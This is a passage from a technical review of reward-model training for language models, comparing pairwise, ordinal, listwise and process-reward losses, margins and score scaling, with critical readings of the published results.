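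Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A leads D by 1.5. The model gives "much better" a probability of 18%, "better" 32%, "slightly better" 23% and "equal" 15%. The remaining 12% goes to ratings in favour of D. The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's rating, so it is 1.70 for "much better" and 1.15 for "better". The loss also penalises leads that are too large. If the annotator said "slightly better", a lead of 6 gives a loss of 4.97, and training pulls the scores together, which strength margins and loss weights never do.

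Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which sums six logistic losses, one per threshold, each larger when the lead is on the wrong side. A lead that is several categories off is on the wrong side of more thresholds, so it gets a larger total loss. This method doesn't model the probability of a rating. The printed formula gives "equal" and "slightly better" the same target range, apparently because of an indexing error. If the code has the same error, the results understate how well this loss works.

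Scores can still grow without limit when the thresholds are learned. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some scorer and thresholds put every training pair in its correct range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. The thresholds kept growing throughout training without this penalty but settled with it.

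The penalty on the thresholds limits scores only indirectly. A pair rated "slightly better" has a threshold on each side, which keeps the difference between its two scores in a finite range. The range for "much better" has no upper end, so training keeps pushing the scores of such a pair apart, however large the difference and however strong the penalty. The scores still stayed stable in the experiments, probably because different pairs share parameters.

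Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as scorers, each on two NVIDIA datasets with strength ratings. Averaged over the six combinations, the scores in per cent on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench were:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Strength margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Loss weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
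| Likelihood, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Symmetric thresholds are equally far from zero on both sides, which is appropriate if swapping the two outputs reverses the rating. This version had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. One of the three older methods was best in four, and the all-threshold loss was best in one.

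The advantage is small given that the experiments ran each setting only once. In a separate test of noisy labels, Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the training ratings up or down by one level. One model scored 84.3 on RewardBench with clean ratings, and 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the ratings moved. The researchers see these scores as evidence of robustness. But more noise should not improve a scorer, so the rise from 80.8 to 84.6 suggests that chance can shift a result by several points, more than the average gap between the best method and the loss weight.

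The plain logistic loss is missing from the main comparison but included in a separate one, where the symmetric version made 282 errors on RewardBench and the plain loss made 433. The paper also reports that the symmetric version's errors were 87% smaller, with the wrong output leading by 0.5 on average rather than 3.8. But these are raw score differences from two models with different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps all of the symmetric model's scores close together, whether they are right or wrong, so the 87% figure doesn't show that its mistakes were less confident relative to its other predictions.

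Better evidence comes from predicting the ratings. On 448 test pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to scorers already trained with the older methods, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Learning the thresholds during training seems to help considerably if a developer wants the gap between two scores to indicate how strongly people prefer one output.

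### Margins without strength ratings

Chittepu and colleagues doubt that people can rate strength reliably, and propose asking a comparative question instead. An annotator sees two preference pairs, perhaps about different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. The lead in the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(d_strong − d_weak)

Each training update treats d_weak as a constant, because otherwise the scorer could lower the loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker pair's lead. The margin still grows as the scorer's leads grow, so the gradient doesn't fade as it does with a fixed margin. Chittepu and colleagues found that training could become unstable, and they limited the margin to between 0 and 10 and computed it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

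The choice of comparisons matters too, because each comparison trains only the scores of the stronger pair. If a developer draws pairs at random, a pair whose preference is stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one nine times as often as a pair whose preference is stronger than only 10%. Random sampling therefore gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss, in addition to setting a margin. An alternative, which the paper calls iterative sampling, compares every pair with the same number of weaker ones, so all pairs have equal influence.

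Other methods need no extra annotation. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the scorer's confidence, and reports gains in ranking accuracy and later tasks. In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the largest margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reverse of the usual practice. They are concerned that the plain loss separates similar outputs too little and overfits the easy pairs.

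APLOT computes its margins separately for each batch of N pairs. For every preferred output i and rejected output j in the batch, including outputs for different prompts, it calculates a cost:

C_ij = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(s_i − s_j))

The cost is high when the scorer represents the two outputs similarly or scores the preferred one only slightly higher, or no higher, than the other. The best value of γ was about 0.5. The method then spreads each preferred output's weight over the rejected ones using optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the lowest total cost. The margin is the sum of the costs, each multiplied by the weight assigned to that pair.

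Under the published formula, each output has a weight of 1/N and the costs are at most 1, so no margin in a batch of 64 could exceed 0.016. Margins that small would hardly change the plain logistic loss, so either the code rescales them or the reported gains have another cause. It is also debatable whether similar outputs should get large margins. If two outputs are similar because they are equally good, a large margin makes the scorer exaggerate a difference that barely exists.

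On a model with 2 billion parameters and 40,000 training pairs, APLOT scored 74.1 on RewardBench, compared with 66.1 for a constant margin of 1 and 64.5 for the plain loss. Li and colleagues took the two lower scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning the methods. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model and the cleaner Skywork pairs, APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of Skywork's own scorer, which used the plain loss. On RM-Bench, APLOT scored higher, with 71.7 against 70.1. Training Skywork's finished scorer further with APLOT raised its RewardBench score to 94.4, but no scorer was given the same extra training with the plain loss, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the margin.

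### Whether better accuracy produced better policies

Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss, the margin and the weight by training policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly, without a separate scorer, as the *LiPO* experiments did. On Arena Hard, where a language model compares outputs with those of a reference model, the three policies won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of the time, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The weight's advantage on RewardBench did not appear in these results.

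Reinforcement learning with the best scorer, which was trained with the weighted loss, gave very different results depending on the algorithm. PPO produced a policy that won 58.6% on Arena Hard, while REINFORCE produced one that won 85.0%. PPO with an older scorer, which was five points worse on RewardBench, reached 49.3%. The better scorer probably helped, but the two scorers also differed in their training data and underlying models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss.

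The results of Chittepu and colleagues are more striking, because accuracy and output quality moved apart. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several versions of DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. A separate reward model then compared each policy's outputs with those of plain DPO:

| Version of DPO | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
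|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin from the dataset's scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Weight from the dataset's scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling improved the reward model's accuracy by almost nine points, yet the resulting policy won less often than those from two other methods that barely changed accuracy. The reward model ranked more of the weak preferences correctly but did worse on the strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the weak preferences, which are noisier. Ranking accuracy counts every pair equally, but a policy may gain much more from avoiding clearly bad outputs than from choosing between two good ones.

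A repeat of the test used 5,000 preferences and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge which preferences were stronger. With random sampling, accuracy was 63%, the same as for plain DPO, but the new policy won 65% of comparisons with the plain DPO policy. Margins from the dataset's scores gave a win rate of 58%.

Some of this improvement probably comes from longer training. Both experiments used twice as many comparisons as preferences, so the new methods made twice as many updates as the others. Chittepu and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per preference in a further test with 7,500 preferences. With one comparison per preference, all methods made the same number of updates. Random sampling then won 57% of the time and iterative sampling 55%, both below the 60% for margins from the dataset's scores. With four comparisons per preference, both sampling methods won 77% of the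 time, but the accuracy of iterative sampling fell from 67% to 65%.

Li and colleagues used their scorer to train a policy with PPO, then tested the policy on nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding. It averaged 58.6, compared with 56.9 for a policy trained with Skywork's scorer and 55.7 before reinforcement learning, and it beat the Skywork-trained policy on seven of the nine. However, these benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, while the scorers had learned which responses people or other models prefer.

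## Ranking losses compared with right-or-wrong labels

A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a newspaper summary is right. For maths and code, developers can therefore train a scorer on right-or-wrong labels, without rankings. Several research groups have instead turned these labels into rankings, and report that the resulting scorers choose better solutions.

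### Scoring each step of a solution

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished solution, while a process reward model scores every step. Scoring each step helps locate mistakes and lets a developer abandon a bad solution early.

The usual training loss for a process reward model is binary cross-entropy. If the model gives a step the score s, σ(s) is the predicted probability that the step is correct. The loss is −log σ(s) for a correct step and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a wrong one, averaged over all steps. A prediction of 80% gives a loss of 0.22 if the step is correct and 1.61 if it is wrong. Because 1 − σ(s) equals σ(−s), this is the same as the pairwise logistic loss when each step is compared with an alternative whose score is fixed at 0. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of being correct, so it is a natural pass mark.

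Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers use Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of about 440,000 solutions with automatic labels. A language model completes each solution several times from each step. If any completion reaches the right answer, the step gets a 1. Otherwise, it and all later steps get a 0. Giving all later steps a 0 is crude, because a later step may follow correctly from a mistaken one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first error, on the grounds that correctness can become ambiguous after it.

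### An ordering built from binary labels

Cross-entropy treats the steps of a solution as unrelated, although each builds on the ones before. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) proposes a ranking loss instead. Its Process Q-value Model (PQM) is meant to score a step by the log-odds that an ideal solver continuing from that step would reach the right answer.

Nobody has an ideal solver, so Li and Li derive only the order of these values. To do so, they assume that after a correct partial solution, the solver is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one.

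Suppose the solver writes a correct next step 95% of the time, and then succeeds 90% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. Before the step, the chance of success is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%, or 86%. A correct step raises it slightly, to 90%, and a wrong step cuts it to 10%. Each further correct step raises the chance again, because it removes one opportunity for a mistake. After a mistake, each further wrong step lowers it, because it removes one opportunity to recover. From lowest to highest, the order is

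last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ start of the solution < first correct step < … < last correct step

Li and Li checked this with Llama-3.1-70B in place of the ideal solver, sampling 32 completions from each step of 256 solutions. The success rate was generally above 50% from correct steps and below 15% from wrong ones. It rose over consecutive correct steps and mostly fell over consecutive wrong ones.

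The PQM loss fixes the score of the starting point at 0. For the correct step in position t among the correct steps, with score s_t, the loss is

−log [ e^(s_t) / (Σ e^(s_c) + Σ e^(s_w + ζ)) ]

The first sum covers the starting point and the correct steps up to and including t, and the second covers all the wrong steps. The loss has the form of a single Plackett–Luce choice of the latest correct step over everything else in the two sums. The margin ζ is added to each wrong step's score, so a margin of 4 multiplies each wrong step's term by e⁴, or about 55.

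The ordering comes entirely from the original 0/1 labels and the positions of the steps, so any improvement over cross-entropy can't be due to richer annotation. The method adds only an assumption about how the chance of success changes along a solution. The loss also never compares two solutions, although best-of-n selection requires comparing them. Fixing the starting score at 0 helps with that comparison, because all solutions to a problem share the same starting point.

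### Gains in choosing solutions

Li and Li trained scorers from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model on the Math-Shepherd labels. Three language models then wrote 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution had the right answer, in per cent:

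| Solutions written by | One random solution | Outcome model | Cross-entropy | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 38.2 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 37.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

Li and Li emphasise the rise from 39.8% to 51.4% on the Llama solutions. The margin that produced this rise did worse than cross-entropy on the other two sets of solutions. Ranking with a margin of 4 did better than cross-entropy on all three sets, but the gains were only 2.6 points (13 problems) on the MetaMath solutions and 2.0 points (10 problems) on the MuggleMath solutions.

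The gain is also large partly because the baseline is weak. On the Llama solutions, the cross-entropy scorer did worse than the outcome model and barely better than choosing at random. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 39.8% with 128, so the extra candidates included wrong solutions that it scored too highly. Ranking with a margin of 2 improved from 47.6% to 51.4% over the same range.

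Results were more consistent on GSM-Plus, a larger set of easier problems. With 128 candidates and a margin of 4, ranking beat cross-entropy by 3.5 points on the MetaMath solutions, 3.4 on the MuggleMath solutions and 1.2 on the Llama solutions. Ranking also helped when the scorer guided a policy step by step as it wrote a solution. Two smaller policies guided in this way solved 31.6% and 29.2% of MATH500 with ranking, compared with 26.4% and 24.2% with cross-entropy.

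The ranking loss did not make up for a shortage of training data. When Li and Li used only a quarter or half of the training set, scorers trained with either loss chose worse solutions from MetaMath and MuggleMath than a random choice would have.

### The margin and the unreliable labels

To see which parts of the loss mattered, Li and Li varied the margin. They saved time by training on the 390,000 shorter solutions, and did not retrain the cross-entropy scorer on this smaller set. The accuracies with 128 candidates from MATH500 were:

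| Loss | MetaMath | MuggleMath | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, ζ = 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| Ranking, ζ = 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| Ranking, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Ranking, ζ = 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Ranking, ζ = 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Cross-entropy, full data | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

Without a margin, ranking did much worse than cross-entropy on two of the three sets of solutions. Ranking with a moderate margin did well on the same data, so the slightly smaller training set can't explain the difference.

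One of Li and Li's examples helps explain the effect. Llama's solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 has three correct steps, followed by a lost minus sign and four wrong steps. PQM scored the correct steps between −0.31 and −0.05 and the wrong ones between −6.8 and −5.4. In the loss term for the last correct step, the starting point and the correct steps contribute 3.6 to the denominator. The wrong steps contribute 0.64 with a margin of 4, but only 0.01 without one. Without a margin, the loss therefore soon stops lowering the scores of wrong steps and mostly orders the correct ones. The margin restores the emphasis on the difference between right and wrong steps, which the binary labels already recorded. Li and Li did not test a version that ignores the order of the correct steps, so it is unclear whether ordering them helps.

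Li and Li tested a loss closer to their theorem, which also ranks the wrong steps against each other. It did worse than the simpler loss at the same margin in 14 of 15 comparisons. With a margin of 4, for example, it reached 40.2%, 34.8% and 46.0%. They blame the labels, because Math-Shepherd marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it.

The poor result may have another cause. The paper's printed formula lowers the loss when a later wrong step scores higher than the earlier ones, the reverse of the order in its theorem. If the code has the same reversal, the result is little evidence about the labels.

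A third version, which keeps only the first wrong step of each solution, provides better evidence. With a margin of 4, it reached 40.8%, 38.6% and 49.8%, worse than the simpler loss on the MetaMath solutions and slightly better on the other two. The labels after the first error therefore seem to add little.

Cross-entropy and ranking both depend heavily on good step labels, as *FreePRM* (2025) points out, and better labels can matter more than the loss. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) kept cross-entropy and changed only the labels. The baseline labelled each step with the share of eight completions that reached the right answer. The new labels measured how much a step raised a language model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. The score on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, rose from 38.8 to 58.8.

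### Comparisons by other groups

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, propose reading solutions backwards as well as forwards. As baselines, they trained forward-reading scorers with cross-entropy, squared error on the same binary labels, and the PQM loss at a margin of 4. They trained on Math-Shepherd and tested on Li and Li's candidate solutions.

Ranking's large gain over cross-entropy on the Llama solutions almost disappeared. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model and accuracy averaged over 8 to 128 candidates, ranking reached 40.6% on MATH500 and cross-entropy 40.2%. In Li and Li's results, the same averages were 47.8% and 41.8%, so ranking fell by about seven points and cross-entropy by less than two.

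Ranking did keep a smaller advantage over cross-entropy. Across three base models, three sets of solutions and two benchmarks, it did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, with an average accuracy of 44.5% against 41.7%. But squared error, which compares each step only with its own label, averaged 44.3%. Ranking was the best of the three losses ten times and squared error seven times. Much of ranking's advantage may therefore come from a weakness of cross-entropy on these labels rather than from comparing steps. The evidence conflicts, however, because Li and Li had found squared error slightly worse than cross-entropy on MATH500.

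*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on false positives, the wrong steps that a scorer accepts. It attributes them partly to unbalanced data. In PRM800K, a large dataset of human step labels, 73% of the steps are correct, so training with cross-entropy can bias a scorer towards accepting steps.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, applies the ordinary pairwise logistic loss to two possible next steps, one correct and one wrong, after the same partial solution. This is closer to ranking candidates for one prompt than PQM is, because PQM compares steps at different points in a solution. To isolate the effect of the loss, they trained two copies of an existing scorer further on identical data, one with cross-entropy and one with the pairwise loss. The original scorer accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, compared with 67.3%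 after training with cross-entropy and 61.8% after training with the pairwise loss.

Part of this reduction could come from the scorer becoming stricter. In a similar run with the pairwise loss, the false positive rate fell from 69.3% to 61.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 7.1%. But the average of the two error rates also fell, from 36.8% to 34.1%, so strictness doesn't explain the whole reduction.

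The full method adds many more pairs by treating later steps of a solution as wrong next steps at earlier points. It accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps and rejected 12.7% of the correct ones. Some of the extra "wrong" steps may be legitimate shortcuts, which could have contributed to the rejections of correct steps. The full method brought little or no improvement on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first mistake in a solution.

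Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra rejections because rejecting a right solution harms best-of-n less than passing a wrong one. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right, and a scorer passes all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If best-of-n picks at random among the solutions that pass, its accuracy can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 77%, however many solutions it draws. With a scorer that rejects some right solutions but never passes a wrong one, best-of-n needs more draws, but its accuracy approaches 100%. The calculation assumes a scorer that returns only pass or fail. One that returns a range of scores can do better or worse, depending on which solutions it scores highest.

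### Whether a classifier can recover the order

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a scorer can learn an order without a ranking loss. They say that a scorer used to choose among outputs needs only order consistency, meaning that it always gives the better of two outputs the higher score. Any increasing function of the true reward has this property, so best-of-n picks the same output with any of them.

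Sun, Shen and Ton's alternative splits each preference pair, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual outputs. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. If it classifies both outputs in a pair correctly, the winner's log-odds are positive and the loser's are negative, so the pair is in the right order. A low classification error therefore guarantees a low ranking error. They also prove that a scorer that agrees closely with the annotators will agree closely with the true order, provided the annotators are reliable on most pairs.

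If all six pairs of bridge summaries are compared, A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C one and D none. The classifier's best predictions are then 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%, which give the right order. But if the only comparisons are A with B and C with D, B gets a 0 for losing to the best summary and C gets a 1 for beating the worst. The classifier would put C above B, whereas a pairwise loss would not determine their order. The method therefore works best when each output's opponents are a random sample.

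Correctness labels don't have this weakness, because a step is right or wrong regardless of which steps it is compared with. This makes the case for a classifier stronger in maths than in the setting for which Sun, Shen and Ton proposed it. A perfect classifier would score every correct step above every wrong one, which is enough to identify a solution that has no mistakes. Li and Li show that cross-entropy is a special case of their theory, in which the ideal solver never goes wrong after a correct step and never recovers from a wrong one. If ranking has an advantage, it must come from how the losses behave with limited data and noisy labels.

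### Losing the pass mark

A ranking is enough to choose the best candidate, but deciding whether to reject all of them, when to stop searching, or which step contains the first mistake requires a threshold. Cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels provides one at 50%, but a pairwise loss doesn't, because adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged.

Agrawal and colleagues consider a correct step with a score of 0.85 and a subtly wrong one with a score of 0.80. They regard this as mostly a success, since a policy that maximises the score will choose the correct step. But if the policy produces only the wrong step, that step will pass any threshold below 0.80. PRISM partly avoids this problem because its scores lie between 0 and 1. The correct step's lead is largest when it scores 1 and the wrong step scores 0, so training pulls the scores towards those values.

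PQM often scores correct steps below its fixed starting score of 0. In the solution with the lost minus sign, σ(s) for the three correct steps was 0.42, 0.49 and 0.48, so the usual pass mark of 50% would have rejected them all. The first wrong step got 0.004, so a lower pass mark would have separated it from the correct steps. Cross-entropy gave the correct steps between 0.85 and 0.92 and the first wrong step 0.63, so the 50% pass mark would have missed the mistake.

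But a lower pass mark doesn't always work. In another solution to the same equation, PQM gave a score of −1.28 to a step with faulty algebra. In a third solution, which was entirely correct, it gave the final step −1.41. No single pass mark can accept that correct step and reject the faulty one. Best-of-n would still choose correctly between the two solutions, because a later step in the faulty solution scored −3.64.

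Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on a larger scale. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math as the base model, ranking chose better solutions than cross-entropy in all six comparisons. The same base model was usually worse at finding the first mistake when trained with ranking. The F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, which combine success on faulty and faultless solutions, were:

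| Part of ProcessBench | Cross-entropy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 28.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 14.0 |

Either a badly placed pass mark or a poorer ordering of steps on hard problems would produce this pattern, and the results don't distinguish the two.

Developers who have binary labels can use some of them to set a pass mark after training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, did this for programs that solve planning problems described in words. They marked a program as right if it returned the known best value, then paired right programs with wrong ones and trained a scorer on the pairs with the logistic loss. They expected the pairs to provide more training data and to discourage the scorer from relying on superficial patterns, but did not compare it with a scorer trained with cross-entropy. The extra pairs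 are not independent evidence, just as pairs split from one ranking are not.

Zhou and colleagues' system accepts the first program it writes if σ(s) is above a pass mark, and otherwise searches for a better one. They tried five pass marks on held-out problems and chose 0.6. On one set of difficult test problems, the system was then 82.9% accurate and made an average of 13.6 calls to the language model. With a pass mark of 0.2, it would have made only 4.6 calls on average, but its accuracy would have been 53.2%, because it would have accepted too many wrong programs.

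## What an ordering leaves undetermined in the scores

Comparisons constrain only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a scorer trained on them has no built-in pass mark. Adding 100 to the scores of the four bridge summaries gives 102.0 for A, 101.8 for B, 101.9 for C and 100.5 for D. The differences don't change (A is still 0.2 above B and 1.5 above D), so every hinge and logistic loss stays the same, whatever its margin or weight.

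The Plackett–Luce loss doesn't change either. Adding c to every score multiplies each strength e^s by e^c, and this factor cancels:

e^(s_k + c) / (e^(s_k + c) + … + e^(s_K + c)) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K))

The probability of the reader's ranking is therefore 11.4% both before and after the change.

A gradient step on a pairwise loss raises the better score exactly as much as it lowers the worse one, and the changes from a Plackett–Luce step also add up to zero. If the four scores could move independently, their average would stay at its starting value of 1.55 however long training ran. In a real network the average does drift because the scores share parameters, but only as a by-product of fitting the gaps between them.

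The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, as Zhao (2026) proves for the Bradley–Terry model in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A scorer could add 100 to every score for the bridge article and subtract 7 from every score for another without changing its loss or ranking accuracy. With K candidates for a prompt, comparisons can determine at most K − 1 independent gaps. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition for a set of log-odds to determine even those gaps, which is that the log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle. For example, if A leads B by 0.2 and C leads B by 0.1, then A must lead C by 0.1.

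### Zero, pass marks and other prompts

Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires all items' scores to sum to zero. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by its labellers scored zero on average. At best, a score of zero then means that an answer is as good as a typical labeller's, and only if the reward model's constants are similar across prompts.

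*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's own outputs, which makes reinforcement learning more stable. For the bridge summaries, this gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.35 and −1.05. Zero is now the policy's average score on that prompt, so even a policy that always names the wrong bridge would have some outputs scoring above zero.

Comparing scores across prompts is equally unsafe. Suppose two summaries of an article about library opening hours score 4.0 and 3.0. Both are above A's 2.0, but subtracting 3 from each would fit the training comparisons just as well and put both below A. A developer who builds a training set from every output that scores above 2.5 may therefore be selecting outputs by which article they summarise rather than by how good they are.

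*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, so uses such as safety filters need an extra calibration step. This can be done by labelling some outputs as right or wrong and fitting the probability σ(a × score + b) to the labels, which provide information that the rankings lack. A single b works only if the scorer's constants are similar across prompts. They may be similar enough within a narrow type of task, such as the planning problems for which Zhou and colleagues used a single pass mark.

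### Listwise training does not learn an absolute scale

As Sargood and colleagues correctly state, rankings determine the reward only up to an additive constant, whereas numerical ratings of the outputs would also reveal the scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that pairwise models learn only differences in reward, while listwise models learn an absolute scale. The Plackett–Luce formula in the same chapter contradicts the claim about listwise models, because adding a constant to every score leaves the formula unchanged. With two candidates, the Plackett–Luce formula is identical to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the two models measure gaps in the same unit.

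A ranking records only that the first response is two places above the third, although the guide also argues that it captures how much better the first is. If many people rank the same outputs, their disagreements carry information about the size of the gaps, but disagreements in pairwise comparisons carry this information too.

A listwise loss can set definite targets for the scores if it uses numbers as well as the order. For image generators, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses numerical rewards to give each image a target that depends on its standing among all the candidates. The targets are still relative, and their size depends on a setting that the developer chooses.

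### What sets the size of the gaps

With the hinge loss, the developer sets the unit of the scores by choosing the margin. Training stops once the scores in every pair differ by at least the margin, so a margin ten times as large tends to give scores about ten times as far apart.

The logistic loss assumes that the noise in people's judgements has a fixed size, and this sets the unit of the scores. If the real noise is twice as large, the fitted scores are half as far apart, even though the outputs are the same.

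If 75% of careful readers prefer B to C, the logistic loss is lowest when B scores 1.10 higher than C. If half of the judgements instead come from people clicking at random, B wins only 62.5% of the time and that gap falls to 0.51. If the judgements never conflict, the gaps depend on when training stops, and a margin inside the logistic loss also changes them.

A large gap between two scores means that people agree on which output is better, not that the difference is important. If 95% of readers prefer a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, the gap is 2.94. If only 75% prefer a summary that names the right bridge to one that names the wrong bridge, because the rest miss the mistake, the gap is 1.10, even though this mistake is far more serious.

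*Attention Limited Reward Learning* adds a further ambiguity by modelling annotators who pay only partial attention to quality and have default preferences, such as for concise answers or familiar formats. Comparisons alone can't separate these influences. A log-odds of 1 could come from a quality difference of 1 and full attention, or from a difference of 2 and half attention. Choices shaped by such a default can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the scorer then learns the default as if it were quality. A strong enough default reverses the order of some pairs.

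### When the gaps change the policy

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling or squashing them makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps. It usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π0, where β sets the price of moving away. Zhao gives the standard proof that the best policy under this objective is

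π(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where r(y) is the score of output y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Giving one candidate a little more probability changes the average score at the rate r and the penalty at the rate β × (log(π/π0) + 1). At the maximum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every candidate, because otherwise moving probability from one to another would improve the objective. So r − β log(π/π0) is also the same for every candidate, and solving for π gives the formula.

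Adding a constant to r multiplies every term by the same factor, which Z cancels. Doubling r does change the policy, in exactly the same way as halving β. If the four bridge summaries start out equally likely and β is 1, the best policies are:

| Scores | A | B | C | D | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Doubled | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
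| Multiplied by ten | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

All three scorers have the same ranking accuracy. Doubling the scores cuts D's probability by about three quarters, and multiplying them by ten makes the policy write A two thirds of the time.

In general, a lead of g multiplies the odds between two candidates by e^(g/β). In the earlier example of a single pair trained with the logistic loss, the lead was 2.9 after 100 steps and 7.6 after 10,000. With β at 1, these leads would multiply the odds of the better output by about 18 and about 2,000. A developer who switches to a new scorer therefore needs to choose β again, even if the new scorer ranks every pair the same way.

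The optimal policy also depends on the starting policy. If the starting policy produced C four times as often as A, then A's lead of 0.1 would only reduce those odds to 3.6 to 1. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring output that the starting policy could produce, while a large β keeps it close to the starting policy. Real training only approximates these optimal policies, because a language model has too many possible outputs to list.

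Some methods remove the overall scale by normalising the scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The scores of the bridge summaries have an average of 1.55 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the normalised scores are 0.74 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.57 for C and −1.72 for D. Doubling the original scores, or adding 100 to them, gives the same normalised scores.

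Normalisation keeps the relative gaps, though, and these can determine whether an output becomes more or less likely. Suppose further training swaps the scores of B and C, so that the order is right. C's normalised score is then 0.41, so C becomes more likely. Evenly spaced scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the same order, but C's normalised score is −0.45, so C becomes less likely. The reader's ranking doesn't determine which set of scores is right.

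Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how far apart the outputs' scores were. Four summaries whose scores differ by hundredths of a point get normalised rewards as large as those of four whose scores differ by whole points, so differences that are mostly noise can have a large effect on the policy.

### Accurate scorers that train slowly

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so it can't show how well a scorer will work in reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should also measure reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the policy's outputs for a prompt. If the four bridge summaries are equally likely, their scores have a variance of 0.37. Scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would rank the summaries perfectly but have a variance of only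 0.000125.

Small gaps slow training because of how policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, work. Take a simple policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each output, where a higher logit means a higher probability. Without a KL penalty, training changes each logit at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

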